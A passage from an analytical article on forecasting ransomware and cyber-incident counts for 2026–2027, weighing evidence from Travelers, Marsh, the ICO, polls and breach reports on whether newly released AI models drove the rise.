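The 10% trend is hard to defend. The number of victims had grown faster than that in each of the previous three years, and a forecaster with Travelers' reports could have seen by November 2025 that the nine-month count was up 50%.

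By definition, the partial and strong forecasts exceed the trend by factors of 1.18 and 1.82, so raising the trend from 10% to 50% raises their median growth to 77% and 173%. Changing only the no-effect forecast to 50% gives weights of 45%, 45% and 10%, but it leaves the partial forecast's 30% below the trend, as if AI protected companies from ransomware.

| Trend without added AI effect | No added effect | Partial effect | Strong scaling |
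|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (illustrative) | 29% | 58% | 13% |
| 15% (growth in 2024) | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| 31% (yearly average, 2023 to 2025) | 51% | 48% | 2% |
| 50% (growth in 2025) | 65% | 35% | 0.3% |

The same 7,561 victims can support a partial AI effect by two to one or count against it by nearly as much, depending on the assumed trend, which is independent of the outcome. The 31% average seems the most sensible choice because it doesn't rely on one exceptional year, and it gives the two forecasts almost equal support. The strong-scaling forecast does badly under any trend that resembles recent history, at least over nine months.

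A cruder method, assuming that every quarter matches the last quarter of 2025, does as well as the mixture. It gives a nine-month count of 7,359, within 3% of the actual count. Most of the year-on-year rise had therefore happened before 2026 began, and before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. However, the last quarter may be seasonally high, in which case staying at that level all year would itself be growth.

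### Is the remaining growth due to AI?

Subtracting the counts in the 2026 reports for the first two quarters (2,405 and 2,274) from 7,561 leaves 2,882 for the third, assuming that Travelers hasn't revised them. Counts were 26% higher than a year earlier in the first half and 74% higher in the third quarter. The timing of that jump doesn't fit the release of GLM-5.3. Pogorelec gives monthly counts from Check Point, a security company, of 964 in July, 1,042 in August and 824 in September. The model wasn't publicly available to download until 28 August, and the count fell the month after. Victims also tend to appear on leak sites some time after the break-in, so any effect of GLM-5.3 should show up mainly in later data.

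If AI lets newcomers in, the number of ransomware groups should rise. Travelers found 89 active groups in the second quarter of 2026, up from 76 a year earlier. Victims per group rose from about 20 to 26, which accounts for more of the increase in total victims. That fits partial automation better than a wave of newcomers, but it also fits experienced affiliates moving to the Qilin group after a rival, RansomHub, collapsed in 2025.

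People who handle these cases disagree about the newcomers. Lauren Winchester, who leads cyber risk services at Travelers, thinks the record number of groups mostly reflects splits and rebranding. She told Hinton (2026, *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In*) that attackers haven't rushed to adopt fully autonomous attacks because old methods still work and access is cheap to buy. Max Henderson of the investigation firm Kroll attributes much of the change in 2026 to AI and says it has opened extortion to people working alone (Hinton, 2026, *Every Month This Year Has Brought More Attacks, Kroll's Incident Chief Says*). Both sources have limits, because Kroll sells incident response and Travelers, as an insurer, sees only its customers.

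Exposure has some direct support. In Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), the share of ransomware cases that began with an exploited external service doubled from 14% to 28% between the second and third quarters, while reported incidents rose 38%. If both figures describe the same cases, break-ins by this route nearly tripled and account for about two thirds of the increase in incidents. That is a larger rise than the strong forecast assumed for a whole year, though it comes from one firm's cases over one quarter. Slower patching could also produce such a rise without any improvement in attackers, because it leaves more services open.

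However, Travelers' own ransomware claims didn't rise in the first half of 2026, and its claims data showed no sign that attackers had become better at finding flaws. Its claims have also grown more slowly than its leak-site count since 2022. Claims have risen 80%, according to Risk & Insurance's *Ransomware Hits Near-Record Highs as AI Governance Gaps Widen Inside Organizations* (2026), while the leak-site count had nearly tripled by 2025. Insured firms may be better protected than others, or refusals to pay may be inflating the leak-site count. If refusals explain much of the gap, attacks grew less than the leak-site count suggests, which leaves less growth that AI could have caused.

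### From victims to dollars

To convert the count into losses, the forecaster has to put back the victims who paid. If a share $s$ of all victims pay and groups name everyone else, the total number of victims is

$$\frac{7{,}561}{1 - s}$$

At GuidePoint's 21% payment rate, that implies about 9,600 victims, of whom about 2,000 paid. The average payment among GuidePoint's clients was $321,000 in the third quarter of 2026, up from $240,000 a year earlier. Rapid7's *The 2024 Ransomware Landscape* (2025) quotes a higher average of $479,237 for late 2024, from the negotiation firm Coveware. The table below takes recovery costs from Murray and colleagues' estimates for smaller firms.

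| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of victims who pay | 10% (assumed) | 21% | 50% |
| Average payment | $240,000 | $321,000 | $479,000 |
| Recovery cost per victim | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |
| Total loss over nine months | $2.7 billion | $6.9 billion | $26 billion |

The middle payment share is consistent with a rough check. Chainalysis traced $813 million in ransoms in 2024, or about 1,700 payments at Coveware's average payment size. If the 5,243 named victims are the ones who did not pay, about 24% of all victims paid.

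Recovery makes up 90% of the middle estimate, so the total depends mostly on the recovery cost per victim, which is uncertain. The assumed cost is probably too high for victims who lost only data, because they have no encrypted systems to restore, and too low for large companies. Chubb cites an average data breach cost of $4.4 million worldwide and more than $10.2 million in the US. Using the worldwide figure would raise the total recovery cost to $42 billion, but that figure covers all kinds of breach, and a typical ransomware victim is a much smaller firm.

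If the partial forecast is right, the growth in AI's effect since 2025 accounts for about 15% of the victims and about $1 billion of the middle estimate. If there was no added effect, both figures are zero. The uncertainty about recovery costs alone is several times larger than $1 billion.

### Common errors

Hindsight bias is the hardest error to avoid. In mid-2025 Travelers thought the high first quarter might prove an outlier. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q3 2025* (2025) concluded that activity had "plateaued albeit at historically high levels". A forecaster who read both could reasonably have expected slow growth, though the record fourth quarter makes that view seem less reasonable than it was. Hindsight can also make a method look better than it is. The medians of 10%, 30% and 100% are illustrations chosen after the outcome was known, so the mixture's closeness to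 7,561 is not evidence that the method works. To test the method, a forecaster has to publish the medians beforehand or follow a rule that leaves no room for adjustment, such as repeating the last quarter.

Switching data sources between years can create or hide growth. Rapid7 counted 5,939 leak-site posts in 2024, while Travelers counted 5,243 victims. Comparing Travelers' 7,837 for 2025 with Rapid7's 2024 figure gives growth of 32% instead of 49%, so a forecaster would extend a much slower trend. For the third quarter of 2026, the research site Comparitech counted 2,627 attacks (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*), GuidePoint counted 2,760 and Check Point counted 2,830.

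Growth rates within each series tend to agree better, as long as the periods match. The security company Forescout counted 4,544 attacks in the first half of 2026, up 25%, and Travelers' count for those months rose 26%. Check Point's count for the third quarter rose 78%, and Travelers' rose 74%. *Ransomware Attacks Rise 50% in Q3, Says NordLayer* (Hemenway, 2026) is an exception, reporting a rise of "more than 50%" for the same quarter.

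Double-counting AI's effect is easy to miss because the trend looks like a no-AI baseline. Suppose AI users' share of attacks rose from 1% to 3% in 2025 and AI tripled their successes. AI then added about 4% to that year's count, and growth without it would have been 44% instead of 50%. A forecast that extends the 50% growth and multiplies by an AI factor counts that contribution again. The error is small here, but it will grow with adoption. If attackers took up AI as quickly as some investigators believe, the 2026 trend will be a much worse no-AI baseline than the 2025 trend.

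### A forecast for 2027

The base is now the 7,561 victims that ransomware groups named in the first nine months of 2026. If the groups keep naming 2,882 victims a quarter, they will name 14% more in the same months of 2027. If growth continues at 40%, they will name about 10,600. A trend of 25% is roughly midway between these two growth rates. The trend should stay below 40% because that rate already includes whatever AI added in 2026.

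The same factors of 1.18 and 1.82 then give medians of about 48% growth for a partial effect and 127% for strong scaling. The weights are 50% for no added effect, 45% for a partial effect and 5% for strong scaling. They are based on the results for the 31% trend, but strong scaling gets slightly more weight than those results support because attackers had GLM-5.3 for only the last month of the scored period. The standard deviation is 0.25 instead of 0.2 to allow for uncertainty about the trend.

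> As of 5 December 2026, we forecast that ransomware groups will name about 10,400 organisations on leak sites from 1 January to 30 September 2027, with an 80% chance that the number is between 7,400 and 15,100.

The forecast resolves on the count in Travelers' quarterly reports, or on eCrime.ch's own count if Travelers stops publishing. There is about an 88% chance that the count exceeds 2026's 7,561. The first nine months accounted for 68% of the year's victims in 2024 and 69% in 2025, so the forecast is equivalent to about 15,200 victims for all of 2027, with a range of 10,700 to 22,100.

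The number of victims could fall because policing can work for a while. CTIIC's *Worldwide Ransomware, 2024* (2025), from a US intelligence centre for cyber threats, credits police operations with slowing growth in attacks from 77% in 2023 to 15% in 2024. Police also arrested suspects linked to the ShinyHunters and KillSec groups in autumn 2026. To reach the upper end of the forecast, the number of victims would have to roughly double, which hasn't happened in any year since 2022. That would probably mean that attackers had quickly adopted open-weight models or that many more victims had stopped paying.

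CTIIC also reported that about half of the attacks in 2024 were in the US. If that share still holds, groups will name about 7,600 American organisations in 2027, and a question with a threshold of 5,000 would be too easy.

The median implies nearly 3,500 victims a quarter, a fifth more than in the third quarter of 2026. Travelers' count for the fourth quarter should appear around February. If it is below 2,900, the forecaster should lower the median early in the forecast period and keep the December version for scoring.

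## Checking forecasts against the incidents of 2026

Leak sites record only one type of crime. Other counts from 2026 give conflicting evidence on whether attacks in general have grown as fast. Incident reports from one insurance broker's clients more than doubled in five months, while breach reports published by US authorities fell by 16%.

### Counts that rose

Clients of the broker Marsh reported 48 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of May and 105 in the last two weeks of October, according to Claims Journal's *AI Advances Coincide With Sharp Rise in Cyber Incidents, Marsh Data Shows* (2026). Meredith Schnur, who leads Marsh's cyber practice in the US and Canada, attributes "a significant number" of the incidents to AI. She also says organisations now take longer to contain attacks. Slower containment alone could raise the count, if clients now report incidents they would once have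 contained before they did any real damage.

Bridgewater Associates, a large American hedge fund, built its own incident series from public disclosures, media coverage and company filings, and adjusted it for reporting delays. *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (Attar and Habib, 2026) describes "ongoing exponential growth" in incidents and a steep rise in the share attributed to AI. Bridgewater now manages money on the assumption that there is a one-in-three chance of an "economically destabilizing" attack within a year.

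By 30 September, CISA had added 246 flaws to its KEV catalog, compared with 245 in all of 2025, according to Stevenson. That is a 34% rise in the monthly rate. However, the catalog lists each flaw only once, regardless of how many companies attackers used it against. Attar and Habib report that the number of zero-days used in attacks has roughly doubled since the first open models with serious hacking ability were released, and that the average time from disclosure to exploitation has fallen from a month to 11 days. With the illustrative 30-day patching half-life used earlier, that drop would raise mean exposure from 22 days to 34.

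Check Point counted 2,550 attempted attacks per week on the average organisation in October, up 32% from a year earlier. Andrew Burger of Blue Lantern Security told Stevenson that many of these are automated scans for weaknesses. If all the added attempts were scans that led to no successful attacks, $a$ would rise, $p$ would fall and the number of victims would stay the same.

British organisations reported 1,371 cyber incidents to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, from July to September. *Record number of cyber incidents reported to UK privacy regulator* (Martin, 2026) calls this the highest figure for any three-month period, though it is provisional. The ICO put most of the incidents in an "other" category, separate from phishing, ransomware and malware, so the figures don't show which kind of attack increased.

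Companies that investigate break-ins also describe a surge. International Business Times' *AI-Powered Cyberattacks Are Overwhelming Security Firms, Leaving Hacking Victims Without Help* (2026) cites a Reuters survey that found sharp increases in incidents and unprecedented demand at some firms. Staff at several British firms told Martin they were turning clients away, while others said they were busy but coping. These accounts are decent evidence of a rise, but they don't reliably show its size, because a small increase can overwhelm a team that is already near capacity, and a victim who calls three firms before one takes the case adds to demand at all three.

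### Counts that stayed flat or fell

Edelman, in *US adults are no more likely to face cyber incidents*, compares polls that Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos ran in June and September. The share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident did not detectably increase between the June and September polls.

A poll can easily miss a moderate increase. A separate survey by the same two organisations, Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026), had 2,015 respondents from a panel recruited by random sampling of addresses. Pollsters weight the answers to match the population, which makes the sample less precise. Suppose each cyber poll was as precise as an unweighted sample of 1,600. If a share $p$ of adults had an incident, the standard error of the change between two polls is about

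$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{1{,}600}}$$

For the polls to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise with 90% confidence, a share of 10% in June would have had to reach nearly 13% in September. A share of 2% would have had to reach about 3.4%, a rise of 70%.

Survey answers also change slowly when the question covers a long period. If people are asked about the past twelve months, answers from June and September cover nine of the same months, so a doubling of the monthly rate over the summer would raise the September figure by only a quarter. Answers about a whole lifetime change even more slowly. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) found in the spring that 17% of US adults had lost money to a scam or cyberattack. If 3% of adults become victims for the first time each year (an invented figure), doubling that rate for six months would add 1.5 percentage points, which is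 less than the survey's margin of error.

Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, an American nonprofit, collects the breach reports that state agencies and the US health department publish. It found 5,429 reports for the first half of 2026, down 16% from a year earlier. After combining reports about the same breach, it counted 1,969 separate events, down 10%. Only 21 states publish the reports they receive, and one in three breaches had no identifiable cause.

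The same data show how much a forecast's score depends on the unit it counts. The reports and other records covered 343 million exposures of personal data, and a single breach in April, at the company behind the Canvas education platform, accounted for nearly 80% of them. But the figure of 275 million for that breach is the attackers' unverified claim, and public filings confirm only about 18,400 people. A forecast of exposed records for the half-year would have been right or wrong depending on whether the scorer accepted the attackers' figure.

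### How strong is the Marsh result?

If incidents are independent, the uncertainty in the ratio between Marsh's two counts is easy to calculate. The standard error of its logarithm is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{48} + \frac{1}{105}} \approx 0.174$$

The ratio is 2.19, with a 95% interval from about 1.55 to 3.1, so chance alone is a very unlikely explanation.

Cyber incidents aren't independent, though. When attackers exploit a flaw in a widely used product or break into a supplier, many companies report incidents at about the same time. If incidents came in batches of four, the standard error would double and the interval would run from about 1.1 to 4.3. With batches of six, the interval would include 1, which means no change. Marsh could largely settle how much this matters by publishing how many of the 105 incidents had a common cause.

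The calendar explains a little of the rise, because the last two weeks of May included a public holiday in the US and the UK and so had nine working days instead of ten. If clients report only on working days, the daily rate rose 1.97-fold. Attacks may also vary by season, which data from the same two fortnights in 2025 would show. The published figures don't include the number of clients. If Marsh had 10% more clients with cyber cover in October than in May, the rise would be about 1.8-fold after correcting for both working days and client numbers.

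The two fortnights may also have been chosen because their counts differed so much. There are twelve fortnights from late May to the end of October. If the true average had stayed at 75 throughout, the highest count would typically be about 1.5 times the lowest. Picking the most striking pair could therefore show a substantial rise in data with no trend. Marsh's ratio is well above 1.5, so attacks on its clients probably did increase, but perhaps by much less than the headline figure.

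### Do the series conflict?

| Series | Whom or what it covers | Periods compared | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh | The broker's clients | Late May and late October 2026 | Up 119% |
| Check Point | Attempts against organisations | October 2025 and October 2026 | Up 32% |
| KEV catalog | Flaws known to have been exploited | 2025 and January to September 2026 | Monthly rate up 34% |
| Epoch AI and Ipsos | US adults | June and September 2026 | No detectable increase |
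| Privacy Rights Clearinghouse | Breaches in published US reports | First halves of 2025 and 2026 | Down 10% |

The two series in the table that extend into October both rose, and so did Bridgewater's. The breach reports stop in June, before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Companies also often take months to notify the authorities, so many of the reports from early 2026 describe break-ins from 2025. The breach reports therefore can't rule out a surge that began in late summer.

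The polls concern a different group of victims. An ordinary person may not notice when a criminal breaks into a company and threatens to publish its files. Nearly all the series are consistent with attacks on companies changing little until the summer and then rising, while attacks on individuals stayed about the same.

The British figures are harder to reconcile. Ransomware reports to the ICO fell from 620 in 2025 to 321 in the first nine months of 2026, a 31% drop in the monthly rate, although leak sites listed about 50% more British victims. Martin says it is unclear whether the ICO counts data theft without encryption as ransomware. If it files those cases under "other", a shift by criminals from encryption to data theft alone could explain both trends. The ICO could check by counting the "other" incidents that involved a ransom demand.

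Adjusting for reporting delays can also create a false surge. An analyst estimates what share of recent incidents has become public and scales up the count accordingly. In an invented example, 1,000 incidents happen in October and 40% normally become public by mid-November. If public concern about AI leads companies to disclose faster, 600 might be known by then. Dividing by 40% gives 1,500, which is 50% too many. Bridgewater's series is open to this error because its latest months depend most on the adjustment. If later versions revise October downwards, the growth was partly a product of the adjustment.

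### One surge and many model releases

MarketWatch's *Here's the precise moment when cyberattacks started increasing exponentially* (2026) reports that the surge in Bridgewater's data coincided with the release of GLM-5.3. Bridgewater had good reason to look at this model, because it can build complete exploits and no developer can cut off a criminal who runs it. Its low price may also attract attackers.

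The coincidence in time adds little to that argument, because AI companies release capable models so often. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both appeared in April, GLM-5.2 in June, and GLM-5.3 in August, and the British and American institutes were testing Kimi K3 in July. If important releases came once a month, every day would fall within about 15 days of one. An analyst who allowed up to two months for attackers to adopt a model could match any surge to at least two releases. GLM-5.3 has two possible dates, the announcement and the release of the weights two weeks later.

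Major software companies also disclosed record numbers of serious flaws in June and July, and attackers could study each fix to find the flaw on machines that hadn't installed it. That could have caused a surge in August and September with the models attackers already had. A very sudden jump would also be surprising if GLM-5.3 was the cause, because attackers need time to build tools around a new model and victims need time to notice attacks. Attar and Habib themselves say that attackers are only starting to learn how to use AI in this way, and that a human usually remains involved.

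### Separating AI from coincidence

An interrupted time series compares what happened after a date with what the earlier trend would have produced. A simple version for monthly incidents $y_t$ is

$$\ln y_t = a + bt + cD_t + s_t + e_t$$

where $a$ sets the starting level, $b$ is the trend, $s_t$ the usual seasonal effect and $e_t$ random variation. $D_t$ is 0 before the release and 1 after it, so the release coincides with a jump by a factor of $e^c$. Marsh's two published counts aren't enough to estimate this equation. Steady growth of 17% a month would turn 48 into 105 between late May and late October, and so would a single jump in September. The ten fortnights in between would help to distinguish them. Because attackers adopt tools gradually, the analyst should also let the slope change after the release.

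A comparison group can remove causes that affect everyone. The ICO's total for all data security incidents also reached a record, 4,604, which leaves 3,233 that weren't cyber incidents, such as emails to the wrong person. AI hacking tools can't have caused those. If cyber reports had risen 30% and other reports 10% (both invented figures), a general increase in reporting could explain part of the rise, and the rise specific to cyber incidents would be

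$$\frac{1.30}{1.10} \approx 1.18$$

or 18%. This works only if whatever made organisations report more misdirected emails had the same effect on their reports of break-ins. Companies whose software updates itself would make another useful comparison group. If attackers use AI mainly to exploit published fixes, these companies should see a smaller rise than similar ones that install updates by hand.

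To test whether the method finds jumps where there shouldn't be any, the analyst repeats the calculation for placebo dates, when no important model came out. If four of 30 placebo dates show a jump as large as the one after GLM-5.3, jumps of that size are fairly common and the match is weak evidence. The placebo dates should come mostly from 2023 and 2024, when models were poor at hacking, because almost any date in 2026 is close to a release.

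Sorting incidents by entry method gives a more specific test, because an AI that writes exploits should increase break-ins through software flaws much more than break-ins with bought passwords. Beazley Security's figures imply that ransomware break-ins through exploited external services nearly tripled in the third quarter, while all others rose only 16%. This difference fits the prediction and is better evidence of AI-written exploits than the date of any surge.

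One bad flaw in a popular product could produce the same pattern, so the cases would have to be sorted again by flaw. If AI is responsible, the increase should be spread over many flaws, including some that were previously too difficult for most criminals to exploit. Some high-profile cases don't fit that explanation. Burger says the attack on FIFA, football's governing body, appears to have involved someone pretending to be an employee. AI may have helped with the impersonation, but better exploits would have made no difference.

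### The outages of November

A series of failures between 11 and 17 November showed how easily people can mistake an outage for an attack. Outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault led to the longest nationwide grounding of American flights in 25 years. The day after Microsoft's outage, Attar and Habib called it "one flavor of disruption" that AI-driven attacks would probably make more common, although they weren't sure that attackers were involved. In *Is AI behind the spate of recent network outages?*, Hubbell (2026) describes worried readers asking whether "rogue or weaponized AI" was responsible, and answers that AI did not appear to have caused any of the outages so far.

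The Associated Press (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures. A forecaster who counted the failures as attacks would have recorded five major incidents in a week when the evidence supported none. The forecaster's error in losses could also be large, since estimates of insurers' losses from the Microsoft outage alone ran from $100 million to $700 million, according to Claims Journal.

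AI may still have played an indirect part. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to urgent patching of flaws that AI had found. No attacker caused the outage, so it isn't an attack, but it may count as counterfactual harm if the agency would have patched more carefully had attackers lacked AI. Forecasters should specify in advance whether they include such accidents, because they can cost billions, as the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 showed.

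Attar and Habib argue that waiting until attacks are clearly reaching important infrastructure would be too late for investors. This is a sensible reason to prepare for an attack, but recording one as an incident requires stronger evidence. An investor can sell shares on a 20% suspicion and buy them back later, but a data series that counts every such suspicion as an incident will be mostly wrong.

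### Which response functions gain support

Estimates of the scaling exponent $\beta$ depend heavily on the data series. The estimates here assume that AI caused all of the rise in each series and that time horizons doubled every 4.7 months. Marsh's counts imply a $\beta$ of about 1.1, meaning that incidents grow slightly faster than capability. Check Point's counts of attempts and the KEV additions each imply about 0.2, as do the FBI's loss figures for 2025. Simple scaling deserves somewhat more weight than it did in the summer, but most of the added support comes from two fortnights of data from one broker.

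Partial automation fits 2026 best because it predicts more attacks by existing criminals with people still in charge, which is roughly what investigators describe. The contrast between companies and individuals also supports the view that difficulty cashing out limits theft from consumers, since banks can still reverse transfers however good the thieves' software is. This support is modest because the second poll was too early to detect any autumn surge.

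The incidents so far give the threshold model little support. Rafe Pilling of Sophos told Martin that three groups, including the well-established Qilin, were the main cause of October's record leak-site count, though several small new groups contributed. Dozens of new groups would be evidence that the threshold had been crossed.

Serious flaws disclosed by major organisations rose about fivefold during the year, while monthly KEV additions rose by a third. So far, attackers have exploited a much smaller share of flaws as AI has uncovered more of them. That is encouraging for defenders, but some exploitation may still be to come, since attackers can return to an unpatched flaw years later. The adaptation model predicts a jump followed by a partial decline, and there hasn't been time for the decline.

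### When to revise a forecast

The size of a revision should depend on how surprising the new data would be under each forecast, allowing for all the ways the data could mislead. For example, the ransomware forecast for 2027 gave weights of 50% to no added AI effect, 45% to a partial effect and 5% to strong scaling. Suppose, for illustration, that these three forecasts had predicted that Marsh's count would grow by 10%, 30% and 100% between May and October.

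| | Weight before | After, if incidents are independent | After, with a realistic spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added effect | 50% | 0.4% | 38% |
| Partial effect | 45% | 11% | 52% |
| Strong scaling | 5% | 89% | 10% |

The middle column uses the standard error of 0.174. The last column uses 0.5, which allows for batches of four incidents and for similar uncertainty about the season, the number of clients and the choice of dates. The same two counts make strong scaling by far the most likely hypothesis under the smaller error, but only double its small weight under the larger one. A forecaster who assumes that incidents are independent will overreact to almost every news story of this kind.

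A few rules, written down before the data arrive, can prevent most overreactions:

- Change the weights a little after any one series, and make a large change only when two series with different filters agree. Marsh's clients and the ICO's reports would qualify, but two newspaper stories about Marsh would not.
- Leave out recent months until at least 90% of their incidents have normally been reported, or use a wider range for them.
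- Replace the model, and not just its weights, if two results in a row fall outside the 80% interval on the same side. If the intervals are right and the errors independent, this should happen only about 2% of the time.
- Revise an input as soon as a better measurement of it exists. An open-weight model that solved Zero Energy would be a reason to raise the estimated uplift at once, without waiting for victims.
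- Keep every old forecast and score it as written.

Quiet periods should also count as evidence. Suppose someone gives equal weight to Bridgewater's one-in-three estimate for an economically destabilizing attack and to an estimate of 5%. If a year passes with no such attack, the weight on Bridgewater's estimate should fall from 50% to 41%. Supporters of the two estimates would first have to agree on what "economically destabilizing" means, for example a single attack that costs at least $50 billion, and on who will estimate the cost.

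By spring 2027, several of the series will cover the months since GLM-5.3 became available. If Marsh's count for late May 2027 is still near 105 and break-ins through software flaws remain high across many products, the case for a lasting AI effect will be much stronger. A return to about 50 would suggest that October was a cluster, or that defenders had caught up.
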